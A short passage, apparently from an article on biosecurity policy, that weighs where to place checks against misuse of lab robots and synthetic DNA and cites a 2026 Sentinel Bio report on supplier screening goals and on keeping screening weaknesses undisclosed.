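Restrictions on the robots themselves would probably achieve little. Opentrons has already sold thousands of them, and because their software is open source, many owners could keep using unrestricted versions. DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories are better places for checks, because they handle each request and can refuse it. Neither kind of check would do much about bioweapons programmes run by other countries, another of Endy's concerns, because those countries may have their own laboratories and suppliers.

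Stronger screening need not make ordinary research much harder. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out 2030 goals for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, including both cheap, easy access for legitimate customers and screening by more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers. However, Monrad and colleagues want it to remain unclear which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Openness helps researchers find errors in a pipetting protocol, but publishing the weaknesses in particular suppliers' screening could help people evade it.
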